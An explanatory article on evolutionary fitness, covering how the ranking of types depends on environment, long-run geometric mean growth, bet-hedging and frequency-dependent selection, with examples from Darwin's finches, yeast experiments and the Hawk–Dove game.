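# Fitness and environment: whether a "best" strategy can be defined without a context

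## What biologists mean by fitness

In evolutionary biology, fitness is a measure of how well a kind of organism survives and reproduces. Biologists use it to explain and predict natural selection, the process in which heritable kinds that leave more descendants become more common over the generations. Fitness is relative to a set of conditions. A plant that thrives in a wet valley may wither on a dry slope, so a biologist who calls it fitter than its neighbour means fitter in a particular place and season, among particular competitors. Whether one plant can be called better without specifying such conditions is partly a mathematical question and partly a philosophical one.

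### Well suited, or good at leaving offspring

Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, recounts that before fitness had a mathematical definition, biologists used the word for an organism's vigour, or for how closely the organism "fitted" its surroundings. Escaping predators and building a nest counted towards fitness, but the peacock's tail, which helps with mating rather than survival, did not seem to. Biologists later widened the term to include reproduction, because selection acts on the number of offspring as much as on the chance of living long enough to have any. Sober writes overall fitness as $pe$, where $p$ is the probability that an egg becomes an adult and $e$ is an adult's expected number of offspring. An animal with $p = 0.5$ and $e = 4$ has a fitness of 2. A frailer one with $p = 0.4$ and $e = 10$ has a fitness of 4, and a robust but sterile one has a fitness of zero.

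The word "fitness" is still used in two senses. In the everyday sense, which philosophers call ecological or vernacular fitness, a fit organism is well suited to its conditions. In the predictive sense, a fit organism has high expected reproduction. The two usually go together, but only the predictive sense is numerical. One attempt to make the everyday sense exact, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to call one organism fitter than another if its traits more fully solve the "design problems" of its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* objects that nobody knows how many such problems there are, or how to measure how much better one organism solves them than another. For example, thick fur helps in winter and hurts in summer, and the definition gives no way to weigh the benefit against the harm. A biologist could weigh them by their effect on the number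 of offspring, but would then be using the predictive sense.

Defining fitness by counting offspring let critics of Darwin argue that his theory was circular. In 1864 the philosopher Herbert Spencer summed up natural selection as the survival of the fittest. If "fittest" just means "leaves the most offspring", the slogan means only that organisms which leave the most offspring leave the most offspring, and no observation could count against it. Critics can quote biologists who define fitness this way, such as C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation", gametes being eggs and sperm. The philosopher Karl Popper at first dismissed the theory as unfalsifiable pseudoscience, and later accepted it as a respectable but untestable principle for organising biology. The usual reply, the propensity interpretation,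 defines fitness as an organism's probabilistic tendency to leave offspring. This tendency helps explain how many offspring the organism actually leaves, much as fragility helps explain why something breaks.

### Types, environments and expected numbers

A type, or strategy, is a heritable trait or behavior whose success biologists compare with that of others. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annual plant whose seeds germinate in a given year with probability $g$ and otherwise lie dormant. Each value of $g$ is a different strategy.

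Evolutionary biologists have little interest in single organisms. A plant of an excellent type may be trampled by a cow in its first week, and a biologist can learn almost nothing about the type from its death. Abrams (2012), in *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness*, therefore separates type fitness from token fitness, which depends on every circumstance that a particular individual meets. According to Sober, the customary link between the two is that a type's fitness is the mean fitness of the individuals that carry it.

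The environment is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction. For a plant, Smith and colleagues include rainfall, pollinators, crowding and the mix of competitors nearby. A plant's environment can therefore change even when the weather doesn't, if its rivals become more common. Biologists call selection that works this way frequency-dependent.

Absolute fitness, $W(X,E)$, is the expected number of surviving offspring that an individual of type $X$ leaves in environment $E$ over one full life cycle. The expected number is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. In Sober's example, an organism has a one-half chance of having no offspring, a one-quarter chance of having one, and a one-eighth chance each of having two and three, so its expected number is 0.875. This is roughly the average over many reruns of the same life in identical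 circumstances. A type with $W = 1$ replaces itself; above 1 its numbers tend to grow, and below 1 they tend to shrink.

Biologists also express absolute fitness as a growth rate. Where generations overlap, two types can have the same expected lifetime offspring but grow at different rates. Smith and colleagues consider a type that gives birth at rate 0.2 and dies at rate 0.1 per unit of time. Its expected lifetime offspring are $0.2/0.1 = 2$, and its numbers grow at a rate of $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. If both rates double, lifetime offspring stay at 2 but the growth rate rises to 0.2, because the generations turn over faster. A fitness value therefore needs a unit, such as per generation or per day, even within one fixed environment.

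### Comparing one type with another

Relative fitness is a type's absolute fitness divided by that of a reference type in the same population. Biologists usually take the wild type, the ordinary unmutated form, as the reference, which gives it a relative fitness of 1. The selection coefficient, $s$, is the difference from 1. For a type $X$ and a reference type $R$,

$$w = \frac{W(X,E)}{W(R,E)}, \qquad s = w - 1.$$

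A mutant with $s = 0.05$ leaves 5% more offspring than the wild type on average, but can still die out. In 1927, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that a single new mutant with a small advantage $s$, in a population of constant size, escapes early extinction with a probability of only about $2s$ if offspring numbers follow a standard random pattern (the Poisson distribution). With $s = 0.05$, the fitter type dies out about nine times in ten.

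Relative fitness determines how a type's share of the population changes. If $p$ is its share now, its expected share in the next generation is $p\,w/\bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average relative fitness of the whole population. Multiplying every relative fitness by ten leaves the shares unchanged. As Smith and colleagues point out, biologists therefore cannot compare relative fitnesses across populations or use them to tell whether a population as a whole is growing or dying out.

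The comparison must also be made under the same conditions. In *Fitness effects of new mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii across two stress gradients*, a study of a single-celled green alga, the researchers took each mutant line's growth rate and subtracted the average growth rate of its ancestors on the same plate. Comparing a mutant under heavy stress with an ancestor under none would have mixed the effect of the mutation with the effect of the stress. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, state explicitly for yeast and bacteria that the fitness of a genetic type is specific to one environment, with all its living and non-living factors.

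### A wet year and a dry year

Two invented types of annual plant show what can happen when conditions change. Type A leaves 3 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, while type B leaves 2 in either. The numbers follow an example by the philosopher Robert Brandon, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with odd and even years instead of wet and dry ones. Suppose that only rain affects how many offspring each type leaves, not the number of plants of the other type nearby.

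| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring of type A | 3 | 1 |
| Offspring of type B | 2 | 2 |
| Relative fitness of A (B = 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Selection coefficient of A | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Start with a field of 100 plants of each type. After a wet year it holds 300 of A and 200 of B, so A's share has risen from 50% to 60%. After a dry year the same field would hold 100 of A and 200 of B, and A's share would have fallen to a third. (A has not shrunk in the dry year, since 100 plants have left 100. It has only lost ground to B.)

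A is fitter than B in the wet year and less fit in the dry year, which is a rank reversal. Changing the reference type does not remove the reversal. With A's fitness set to 1, B's relative fitness is 2/3 in the wet year and 2 in the dry year, so the ranking within each year stays the same. B's output is the same in both years, but its rank changes because A's output changes. Whether A or B is fitter therefore depends on the year.

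### Three meanings of "objective"

Calling fitness "objective" can mean at least three different things. It can mean that fitness is mind-independent, so that facts about it hold whatever anyone thinks and however anyone describes them. It can mean that fitness is environment-independent, with the same value everywhere. Or it can mean that one type is best in all environments. In the example, fitness is objective only in the first of these senses. A's fitness changes with the rain, and neither type is best in both years, but a botanist who believes that A is fitter in dry years is wrong, and a count of seedlings will show it.

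Ordinary physical properties can depend on circumstances in the same way. Defenders of the propensity interpretation often compare fitness with fragility and magnetism, because a vase can be fragile without ever breaking. A rubber ball bounces at room temperature but shatters after a bath in liquid nitrogen. Iron can hold a stronger magnetisation than cobalt at room temperature, but it loses its strong magnetism above about 770 °C, while cobalt keeps its own to roughly 1,100 °C. At 900 °C, therefore, cobalt is the more magnetic metal. Magnetism is still an objective property despite this rank reversal, but a statement of how magnetic iron is has to include a temperature. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, likewise includes the conditions in the definition of fitness, as a propensity to survive and reproduce in particular environments and populations for a specified number of generations.

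Researchers' choices about how to measure fitness pose a harder problem for mind-independence. Fink and Manhart compare two common statistics for a mutant microbe that shares a flask with the wild type. Fitness per cycle is how far the mutant's growth exceeds the wild type's in one round of growth, on a logarithmic scale. Fitness per generation divides that lead by the wild type's growth. Suppose one mutant doubles 6 times while the wild type beside it doubles 4 times, and a second mutant doubles 10 times while the wild type beside it doubles 7 times. The second mutant has the larger lead per cycle (3 doublings against 2), but the first has the larger lead per generation (50% against about 43%). When Fink and Manhart simulated competitions using growth data from yeast mutants, they found large differences between the two statistics in how individual mutants ranked.

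Both statements about the two mutants are true, and they answer different questions, so they do not show that fitness is subjective. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, hold that no measure of fitness is universally correct, because the right one depends on the question and on the assumptions of the model. Abrams distinguishes the average that a biologist computes, which depends on the sample and the method, from the underlying tendency it estimates, which does not. A researcher's question determines which tendency to study, but the available data and equipment do not affect its value. Whether such a tendency is a real property of organisms remains in dispute. Smith and colleagues report that they disagree with one another about whether fitness merely reflects births, deaths and the like, or is a real property that these measure imperfectly.

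One type can be best in every environment even if every type's fitness varies with the environment. The wet and dry years make this easy to miss, because in that example fitness varies and neither type is best in both years. Suppose we add a type C that leaves 4 offspring in a wet year and 3 in a dry one. Its fitness depends on the environment, but it beats A and B in both years. Among a finite set of types, the lack of a single best type does imply that fitness depends on the environment, because if each type had the same fitness everywhere, the ranking would never change and at least one type would always be best. Showing that C is best in every environment would require comparing it with every rival in each one, and a single flood year in which C leaves no offspring and B leaves 2 would disprove the claim.

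## How the fittest type changes with the environment

Type C beats A and B in both wet and dry years, so a field that started with all three would soon hold mostly C. If types like C arose easily, they would have taken over long ago, and rank reversals would be rare. Biologists usually explain the scarcity of such types by trade-offs, in which improving one trait makes another worse. A plant has limited sugar each season, and sugar used to grow deep roots cannot go into seeds. Deep roots help only when water is short, so a deep-rooted type can leave more offspring than a shallow-rooted one in a dry year but fewer in a wet year.

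A trade-off produces a reversal only if the environment changes enough to alter which trait matters more. Where water is always scarce, the deep-rooted type is the fittest every year. A type's fitness can also vary greatly from place to place without a reversal, as type C showed. *The loci of environmental adaptation in a model eukaryote* reports that across 233 environments, one yeast strain's maximum growth rate ranged from 0.68 to 1.06 times its rate in a standard medium. To find reversals, biologists have to compare at least two types across the same environments.

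### Two droughts on Daphne Major

Peter and Rosemary Grant studied ground finches every year from 1973 on Daphne Major, a small Galápagos island. The medium ground finch, *Geospiza fortis*, eats seeds, and the size of its beak limits which seeds it can crack. Grant (2002), in *Selected Abstracts*, a collection of summaries of his papers, describes two droughts. In 1976–77, large birds with deep beaks survived better than small ones because they could crack the large, hard seeds that made up most of the food. In the drought of 1984–86, selection on beak traits was in the opposite direction.

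Both periods were dry, so rainfall alone cannot explain the reversal, but the food supply had changed between them. Gibbs and Grant (1987), in *Ecological Consequences of an Exceptionally Strong El Nino Event on Darwin's Finches*, report that 1,359 mm of rain fell on the island during the El Niño of 1982–83, ten times the previous wet-season record. The total weight of seeds rose about tenfold, and the share of small seeds rose from 20% to more than 80% at the peak. The birds in the second drought were therefore probably eating a different mix of seeds, for which a deep beak was no advantage. The opposite rankings in the two droughts are contradictory only if the environment is described by rainfall alone, without the seeds.

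*Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2002) places these episodes in a longer series. Each year, the Grants compared the average size of the birds that survived to the next year with the average before the deaths. Selection on body size occurred about once every three years in both of the species they studied. In the medium ground finch, it favoured large and small size equally often. In the cactus finch, *Geospiza scandens*, selection repeatedly favoured large bodies and never favoured small beaks. The two species lived through the same weather on the same island, but the cactus finch depended on cactus seeds and flowers in the dry season, so a change that reversed which size survived best in one species did not necessarily do so in the other.

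Most of these effects were modest, with survivors usually differing from the starting population by less than 0.15 standard deviations and rarely by more than 0.5. But size and beak shape are strongly heritable in these birds, and the Grants' predictions from survival and heritability matched the change in the next generation fairly well (a correlation of 0.83 across ten cases). The survival figures are therefore evidence about which heritable types did better, not just about which individuals were lucky.

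But they cover only one part of fitness, the chance of surviving ($p$ in Sober's notation), and leave out the number of offspring ($e$). The Grants cite earlier analyses in which body and beak measurements had little influence on how many breeding offspring a bird produced over its life, possibly because good and bad years partly cancel out. Average shape can also change for reasons other than selection. The cactus finch's beak became blunter in the 1990s mainly because some birds had interbred with the medium ground finch. Competitors matter too. Grant and Grant (2006), in *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches*, report that the medium ground finch's beak shifted again when it and a competing species that had arrived 22 years earlier depleted the food supply.

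### Yeast mutants in 45 environments

Finches allow only one comparison a year, in whatever conditions occur, while yeast allow hundreds at once in conditions the experimenter chooses. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020), in *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, measured the fitness of 292 yeast mutants in 45 environments. Each mutant carried a DNA barcode, a short sequence that identifies it. The researchers mixed the mutants with nine times as many cells of the ancestral strain, moved a sample to fresh medium every 48 hours (about eight generations of growth), and sequenced the barcodes at five time points. They calculated each mutant's fitness relative to the ancestor from how quickly its barcode became more or less common, using a logarithmic scale on which the ancestor scores 0.

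All 292 mutants had evolved in medium with limited glucose, and all were fitter than the ancestor there. The 45 environments were nine repeats of this home condition on different occasions, 16 slight variations and 20 stronger changes, such as added salt, drugs or a different interval between transfers. Across the repeats and slight variations, the order of the mutants stayed largely the same. Mutants with a broken copy of the gene *IRA1* were the fittest in the home condition and generally remained so, while mutants in two other genes, *GPB2* and *PDE2*, had similar fitness and occasionally swapped ranks.

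The stronger changes to the environment changed this ranking, and the broken-*IRA1* mutants, the fittest type in the original environment, became one of the least fit. In medium with a high concentration of table salt, they fell to an average of −4.2 and the *PDE2* mutants to −3.4, both far below the ancestor, but the *GPB2* mutants were not especially sensitive. Broken *IRA1* was also a serious handicap when the researchers waited five to seven days between transfers, leaving the cells for a long time without growth.

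Kinsler and colleagues describe this pattern with a simple formula. Suppose that each mutation changes several underlying traits, and that the environment determines how much each trait counts. The fitness of mutant $i$ in environment $j$ is then

$$f_{ij} = p_{i1}e_{1j} + p_{i2}e_{2j} + \dots + p_{ik}e_{kj},$$

where $p_{i1}$ is the mutation's effect on the first trait and $e_{1j}$ is the weight of that trait in environment $j$. An invented case shows how the ranking can flip. Mutant M changes two traits by 3 and −2, and mutant N changes them by 2 and 0. Let the first trait always have weight 1 and the second have weight $w$. M's fitness is $3 - 2w$ and N's is 2, so M is fitter as long as $w$ stays below 0.5. Small changes in $w$ near zero leave the order alone, and a large one reverses it.

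If fitness depended on a single trait whose weight was always positive, changing the environment could not reorder the mutants. In the 25 mild environments, one such component accounted for 95% of the variation in fitness, and seven smaller ones accounted for most of the rest. Some components that had very little effect on fitness near the home environment had a large effect in distant ones. This means the mutations already had side effects that hardly affected fitness at home.

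Two features of the design limit the conclusions we can draw from the stable order near home. Kinsler and colleagues classed an environment as mild if the mutants' fitness there stayed close to its usual home values, so some stability follows from the classification itself. They also chose mutants that had already succeeded at home, which have more room to lose fitness than to gain it when conditions change. A random sample of mutations might show a different mixture of gains and losses.

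More recent work suggests that the changes in ranking have some structure. *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments* tests whether more hidden traits affect fitness as yeast are moved to environments less like the one they evolved in, and finds that they do not. The alternative is that only a few traits matter in each environment, and the environment changes which ones. Udekwu and Marx (2026), in *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, conclude from these results that growth across environments is fairly predictable. Rank reversals would then still occur but be easier to forecast.

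### Mutations that help almost everywhere

Some of the yeast in the experiment had doubled their whole genome, going from one copy of each chromosome to two, with no obvious drawback. These diploids had a similar advantage over the ancestor in all 45 environments that Kinsler and colleagues tried, mild and strong, so if only these two types are compared, the diploid is the fitter in every environment tested.

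The diploids are still not a type C, because the broken-*IRA1* mutants beat them in their home environment. A mutation can thus improve on the ancestor in every environment without producing the best type in every environment. This means a search for generally useful mutations can succeed even if there is no universal winner to find.

General improvements also seem to be less common than ones that depend on the environment. In *Evolution of haploid and diploid populations*, researchers evolved barcoded yeast in several environments and tested the successful lineages in the others. Most of the lineages did better in some of these other environments and worse in others. Lineages with mutations in the same gene tended to behave alike, which fits the idea that a modest number of shared traits explains these changes from helpful to harmful.

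### Why long-run growth follows the geometric mean

Knowing that A wins in wet years and B in dry ones does not tell us which wins over a century. Population growth multiplies. If a type's numbers triple one year and stay level the next, they have tripled over the two years, whereas two years of doubling would have quadrupled them. After $T$ years, a type that started with $N_0$ individuals has

$$N_T = N_0 \times W_1 \times W_2 \times \dots \times W_T,$$

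where $W_1$ is its absolute fitness in the first year, and so on. The steady yearly factor that would give the same result is the $T$-th root of the product of the fitnesses, their geometric mean. The ordinary average, which adds the numbers and divides by how many there are, is the arithmetic mean.

When wet and dry years alternate, A and B both have an arithmetic mean of 2, but after ten years one B plant has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ descendants and one A plant has $3^5 = 243$. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 512 for B, which is the nine-year total.) The order of the years does not affect these totals. A's geometric mean is $\sqrt{3 \times 1}$, or about 1.73. Variation always makes the geometric mean lower than the arithmetic mean. When the swings are not too large, the difference is roughly the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean. For A, this approximation gives $2 -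 1/4 = 1.75$.

If a fraction $p$ of years are wet, A's arithmetic mean is $3p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 2p$, which exceeds B's 2 when $p$ is above 0.5. A's geometric mean is $3^p \times 1^{1-p} = 3^p$, which exceeds 2 only when $p$ is above $\ln 2/\ln 3$, about 0.63.

| Share of wet years | A's arithmetic mean | A's geometric mean | B's mean (either kind) | Faster long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.55 | 2 | B |
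| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.73 | 2 | B |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.93 | 2 | B |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.16 | 2 | A |

The two averages disagree when the probability of a wet year is between 0.5 and 0.63. For example, if each year is wet with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the expected number of descendants of one A plant after ten years is $2.2^{10}$, or about 2,656, compared with 1,024 for B. But A overtakes B only if at least seven of the ten years are wet, which has a probability of about 38%. A's expected number is high because it leaves so many descendants in a minority of very wet decades. The chance that A is ahead falls to about 24% after 100 years and to between 2% and 3% after 1,000. B is therefore the safer prediction over long periods, even though A always has the larger expected number.

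Melbinger and Vergassola (2015), in *The Impact of Environmental Fluctuations on Evolutionary Fitness Functions*, found a similar penalty for fluctuating growth in a model where two types grow continuously and compete for limited room. One type grows faster on average by an amount $s$, but its growth rate fluctuates with strength $\Delta$, while the other grows steadily. Starting from equal numbers, the two are equally likely to take over when $s = \Delta^2/2$. A fluctuation of 0.5 therefore cancels an advantage of 0.125, and doubling it cancels four times as much. Since $\Delta$ depends on both the type's sensitivity and how much the environment varies, the faster type tends to win when the environment varies little and the steadier type when it varies a lot, even if average conditions are the same.

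Variation between places affects growth differently from variation over time, because members of a type can be in different places at once. Suppose half of the A plants grow in wet spots and half in dry ones every year, and the seeds scatter at random. The A plants then leave an average of 2 offspring each year, so after ten years A has multiplied 1,024-fold, the same as B. If the seeds instead stay where they fall and nothing limits growth, a founder in a wet spot has 59,049 descendants after ten years and one in a dry spot has 1, for an average of 29,525. The encyclopedia's remark that B's advantage also holds when A's output varies by location is therefore wrong for large populations of this kind. The geometric mean applies when the whole type goes through good and bad conditions together.

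### Yeast in alternating conditions

The calculation with A and B assumes that a dry year has the same effect whatever came before it. In yeast, this kind of assumption can fail. Salignon, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Genomics of cellular proliferation in periodic environmental fluctuations*, measured 3,568 mutants, each lacking one gene, while conditions switched back and forth. When the stress was salt, a mutant's fitness depended heavily on how quickly the conditions alternated, and dozens of mutants multiplied unusually fast when they alternated quickly. The speed of alternation would have made no difference if only the share of time under stress mattered.

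A mutant's fitness can depend on past environments as well as the current one. Mathur, Abreu and colleagues call this "environmental memory" in *Predictability of Evolution in Fluctuating Environments Despite History-Dependent Fitness Effects*. Their earlier measurements had shown that a yeast mutant's fitness in one part of a two-part cycle can differ drastically from its fitness when that environment stays constant. But a mutant that does better than expected in one part usually does worse than expected in the other, so its fitness over the whole cycle is largely predictable from its fitness in the constant environments.

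The group then tried cycles of three environments in both possible orders. Individual mutants performed differently in the separate parts of the cycle but had similar fitness over the complete cycle, and strains that evolved under the two orders ended up similar. This supports multiplying fitness values across environments as an approximation, at least for cycles like these. However, the source is a conference abstract for a paper still in preparation, and it gives no figures for how close the match was. Salignon and colleagues' result is also a reason for caution about using the approximation for fast cycles, where cells may still be adjusting to one change when the next arrives.

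Reversals can also be seen in the make-up of a mixed population. *Fluctuating Environments Maintain Genetic Diversity through Neutral Fitness Effects and Balancing Selection* reports that populations of yeast mutants kept much more genetic diversity when their nutrients fluctuated than when the supply was constant. Some mutants, including those with the highest and lowest short-term fitness, rose and fell in frequency as the nutrients changed. In the wet-and-dry model, such swings could not preserve both types indefinitely, because one type gains over each full cycle unless their geometric means are exactly equal. The coexisting yeast mutants may have been nearly equal in fitness over the cycle, some may have been disappearing slowly, or mutants may have had an advantage when they were rare.

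### Landscapes that move

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed set of types. Over longer periods, mutations add new types, and which mutations succeed depends on the population's history. Biologists often picture this as a fitness landscape, in which each genetic type has a position and its fitness is the height of the ground there. Selection moves a population uphill. In a constant environment, the population may stop on a low hill even if a much higher one is nearby, because any single mutation from the top of the low hill leads down.

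A change of environment reshapes the fitness landscape, which some biologists then call a seascape. A type that was on a peak can then be on a slope, where a new series of mutations leads uphill. When the original environment returns, the population may start its climb from a better position. Abreu's *Predicting evolutionary trajectories amid environmental fluctuations* describes a theoretical prediction that alternating between two environments with correlated landscapes can adapt a population to one of them better than evolution in that one alone. She reports preliminary confirmation.

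Environmental fluctuations can help or hinder evolution (AZoLifeSciences, *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution*, 2025), and the effect depends on how the environment fluctuates. *Surfing on the seascape*, a mathematical model of adaptation, treats the speed of the changes and the similarity of the environments as separate influences on whether a population keeps up. Researchers at the University of Vermont evolved digital organisms in 105 different variable environments, because studies that use a single pattern of change often draw broad conclusions from it.

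A population does not simply return to its earlier form when the direction of selection reverses. On Daphne Major, both finch species had a different average body size and beak shape at the end of the 30 years than at the start, and the Grants concluded that nobody could have predicted the outcome at the beginning. They could predict how the finches would respond to a particular episode of selection, but not which episodes would occur.

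### Bet-hedging

When the next year's conditions are unpredictable, a type may do better by producing a mixture of offspring, which biologists call bet-hedging. For example, half the offspring of a new type, M, might develop like A and half like B, whichever their parent resembled. M leaves an average of 2.5 offspring in a wet year and 1.5 in a dry one. Over eight years, five of them wet, one M plant has $2.5^5 \times 1.5^3$, or about 330, descendants, compared with 256 for B and 243 for A.

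M's arithmetic mean over those years is 2.125, lower than A's 2.25. M still wins because it does less badly in the dry years, though this protection means that some of its members do poorly in any given year. Spreading the risk works only because M's members differ from one another within the same year. If all M plants behaved like A or all behaved like B, chosen at random each year, most of the benefit would disappear.

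In other cases a type must hedge to survive. One example is Smith and colleagues' annual plant, whose seeds germinate with probability $g$. Suppose that a seed which germinates leaves 4 seeds in a wet year and none in a dry year, that dormant seeds always survive, and that half of the years are wet. A seed that germinates leaves 2 seeds on average, while a dormant seed remains 1. Yet a type whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first dry year. A type with $g = 1/3$ doubles in wet years and shrinks to two-thirds in dry ones, for long-run growth of about 15% a year. No other value of $g$ does better under these assumptions.

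*Memory shapes microbial populations* describes persisters, bacterial cells that do not grow but can survive antibiotics that kill their growing neighbours. Persisters miss the chance to multiply when there is no antibiotic, but they allow the population to regrow after treatment. Cells can become persisters by chance, which is bet-hedging in the strict sense, or in response to conditions such as a lack of nutrients. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) lists further evidence of bet-hedging, including drug-tolerant cells in breast cancer and the way microbes use different sugars.

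An organism that can detect the conditions in time has less need to hedge. A plant that developed like A in every wet year and like B in every dry one would leave 3 offspring in each wet year and 2 in each dry one, giving it 1,944 descendants over the same eight years. Chatterjee and colleagues calculated the benefit of such information in a model with two equally common environments and two forms of organism. A population grows faster when its forms match the environment than when they are unrelated to it, and it gets 60% of the largest possible gain if 80% of individuals on average have the form that suits the current environment. An 80% match corresponds to 0.28 bits of information, and a perfect match to 1 bit. When the environment switches too fast for the mix of forms to adjust, most of the gain disappears.

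### Which years to count

The best amount of hedging depends on the share of wet years, $p$. If a fraction $m$ of a type's offspring develop like A and the rest like B, its geometric mean is highest at $m = 4p - 2$ for $p$ between 0.5 and 0.75. The best type is pure B when half the years are wet, the even mixture M when five in eight are, and pure A when three in four or more are. "Best on average" therefore has a definite meaning only for a given frequency of each environment, even when the average is the geometric mean.

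These frequencies can be estimated from past records, but the records can mislead. The 1983 El Niño brought Daphne Major more than five times as much rain as any earlier wet season. A distribution based on the earlier records would have given almost no weight to such a year or to the abundance of small seeds that followed. The Grants say that they would have reached different conclusions if they had stopped after ten years. A longer record helps only if the future resembles it. If the share of wet years rises from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, B does better than A under the old climate but A does better under the new one, and an average over both periods describes neither climate. Researchers must also decide which conditions to include in the distribution, and including every conceivable environment raises its own difficulties.

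A type that is the fittest in every environment is the fittest overall, however the environments are weighted. C is such a type if every year is either wet or dry. But if the flood that wipes out C's offspring comes even once in a thousand years, C's geometric mean is zero and B outlasts it.

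## When fitness depends on what others do

The comparison of types A and B was based on the assumption that a plant's output depends on the rain and not on which types grow around it. This is false for many organisms, because neighbours eat the same food, compete for the same mates and attract the same predators. By changing the mix of types in a population, selection also changes the conditions that determine which type is fittest. The fittest type in one generation can be the least fit a few generations later, even if the weather never varies.

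### Common, rare and crowded

Under negative frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness falls as it becomes more common. In some plants, for example, two individuals cannot mate if they carry the same version of a certain gene, so a plant with a rare version has more possible partners. Under positive frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness rises as it becomes more common. Warning colours on poisonous butterflies work this way, because birds have to taste a few before they learn to avoid the pattern. Suppose birds eat 50 butterflies of each pattern before they learn. If 1,000 butterflies have one pattern and 60 have another, the birds kill 5% of the common type and 83% of the rare one. If the numbers were swapped, the death rates would swap too, even though the two patterns are equally good warnings.

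Negative frequency dependence can therefore protect a rare type, while positive frequency dependence tends to eliminate it. Han and Wang (2023), in *Effect of Feedback between Environment and Finite Population*, simulated a single newcomer in a population of 100. Strong positive feedback cut the newcomer's chance of taking over to nearly zero, even if it was the fitter type at the start. Negative feedback raised that chance.

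Density dependence, by contrast, concerns the total number of individuals, whatever their types. If crowding halves the output of A and B alike, their relative fitness stays the same. But crowding can also hurt one type more than another, as when neighbours shade a short plant, and then the ranking may depend on density even if the mix of types has no effect. A biologist can separate the two effects by varying either the mix or the total number while holding the other constant.

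A strain's fitness can depend on how common it is, even in simple laboratory populations, where biologists often assume that frequency makes little difference. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) studied five mutations that had repeatedly succeeded in a long-running experiment on the bacterium *E. coli*. They built strains with one or two of the mutations and started competitions with one strain at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the population. In about 80% of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on its share of the population, usually shrinking as that share grew.

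Part of the explanation is that faster-growing bacteria use up the glucose sooner. A mutant's lead over one round of growth is

$$s = T(r_m - r_w),$$

where $r_m$ and $r_w$ are the growth rates of the mutant and its rival, and $T$ is the time until the glucose runs out. The type in the majority sets $T$. If the population grows a hundredfold in each round and the mutant grows 10% faster, its lead is about 0.46 when it is rare and 0.42 when it is common. This mechanism can shrink an advantage but never turn it into a disadvantage. In at least two pairs the sign did change, so other interactions must have been at work, and those strains could in principle coexist.

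The strains all came from one ancestor and grew in one medium, so the 80% is not an estimate for microbes in general. But the researchers chose those conditions to keep interactions simple, and frequency would probably matter at least as much in a richer setting. The result also affects how to interpret the measurements of yeast in 45 environments. The mutants in that experiment together made up only a tenth of the starting population, so their fitness values describe rare types and might not hold for a mutant that had nearly taken over.

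### Why many species have about as many males as females

The geneticist Ronald Fisher gave the best-known example of negative frequency dependence in 1930. A male can often father children with many females, so a population could grow fastest with few males. Yet many species have roughly equal numbers of both sexes. Fisher began with the fact that every child has one mother and one father, so if males are rarer than females, the average male must have more children than the average female.

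Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, and each female has four surviving children. The 320 children have 20 fathers, so a male has 16 children on average and a female has 4. If these numbers persist, a mother of four daughters can expect 16 grandchildren and a mother of four sons can expect 64. A heritable tendency to have sons will therefore spread. As it does, males become less rare and the advantage of having sons shrinks. Once the sexes are equally common, sons and daughters each have four children on average, so a family of four yields an average of 16 grandchildren whatever its mix. If males become the majority, daughters yield more grandchildren than sons.

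Strictly, Fisher's argument predicts equal total investment in the two sexes, not equal numbers. If a son takes twice the resources to raise that a daughter does, the population settles at one son for every two daughters. The argument also assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In some parasitic wasps, brothers compete mainly with one another, and mothers produce mostly daughters.

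Having more sons is thus the fitter strategy in one population and the less fit in another. Mothers who had more sons left more grandchildren than their neighbours did, but as their strategy spread, the population grew more slowly. With 80 females among 100 adults, the next generation has 320 members, but with 50 females it has only 200.

### Hawks and doves

The Hawk–Dove game shows both effects in a model of animal fights. Two animals of the same species compete for food. An animal that plays hawk fights until it wins or is injured, while one that plays dove threatens but retreats if attacked. Suppose the food raises an animal's fitness by 4 and an injury reduces it by 10. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the food or being injured, for an average of $(4-10)/2 = -3$. Two doves get an average of 2 each.

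| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

If a fraction $h$ of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, the average payoffs are

$$\text{hawk: } -3h + 4(1-h) = 4 - 7h, \qquad \text{dove: } 0h + 2(1-h) = 2 - 2h.$$

These are equal when $h = 0.4$, the prize divided by the cost of injury. Both types then earn 1.2.

| Share of hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Population average |
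|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 (for a first hawk) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 70% | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| 100% | −3.0 | 0.0 (for a first dove) | −3.0 |

To turn payoffs into fitness, suppose every animal would have ten offspring without any contests, and each unit of payoff gained or lost adds or removes one. A population with 10% hawks then has 11.1% in the next generation, and one with 70% has 66.7%. The population moves towards 40% hawks from either side.

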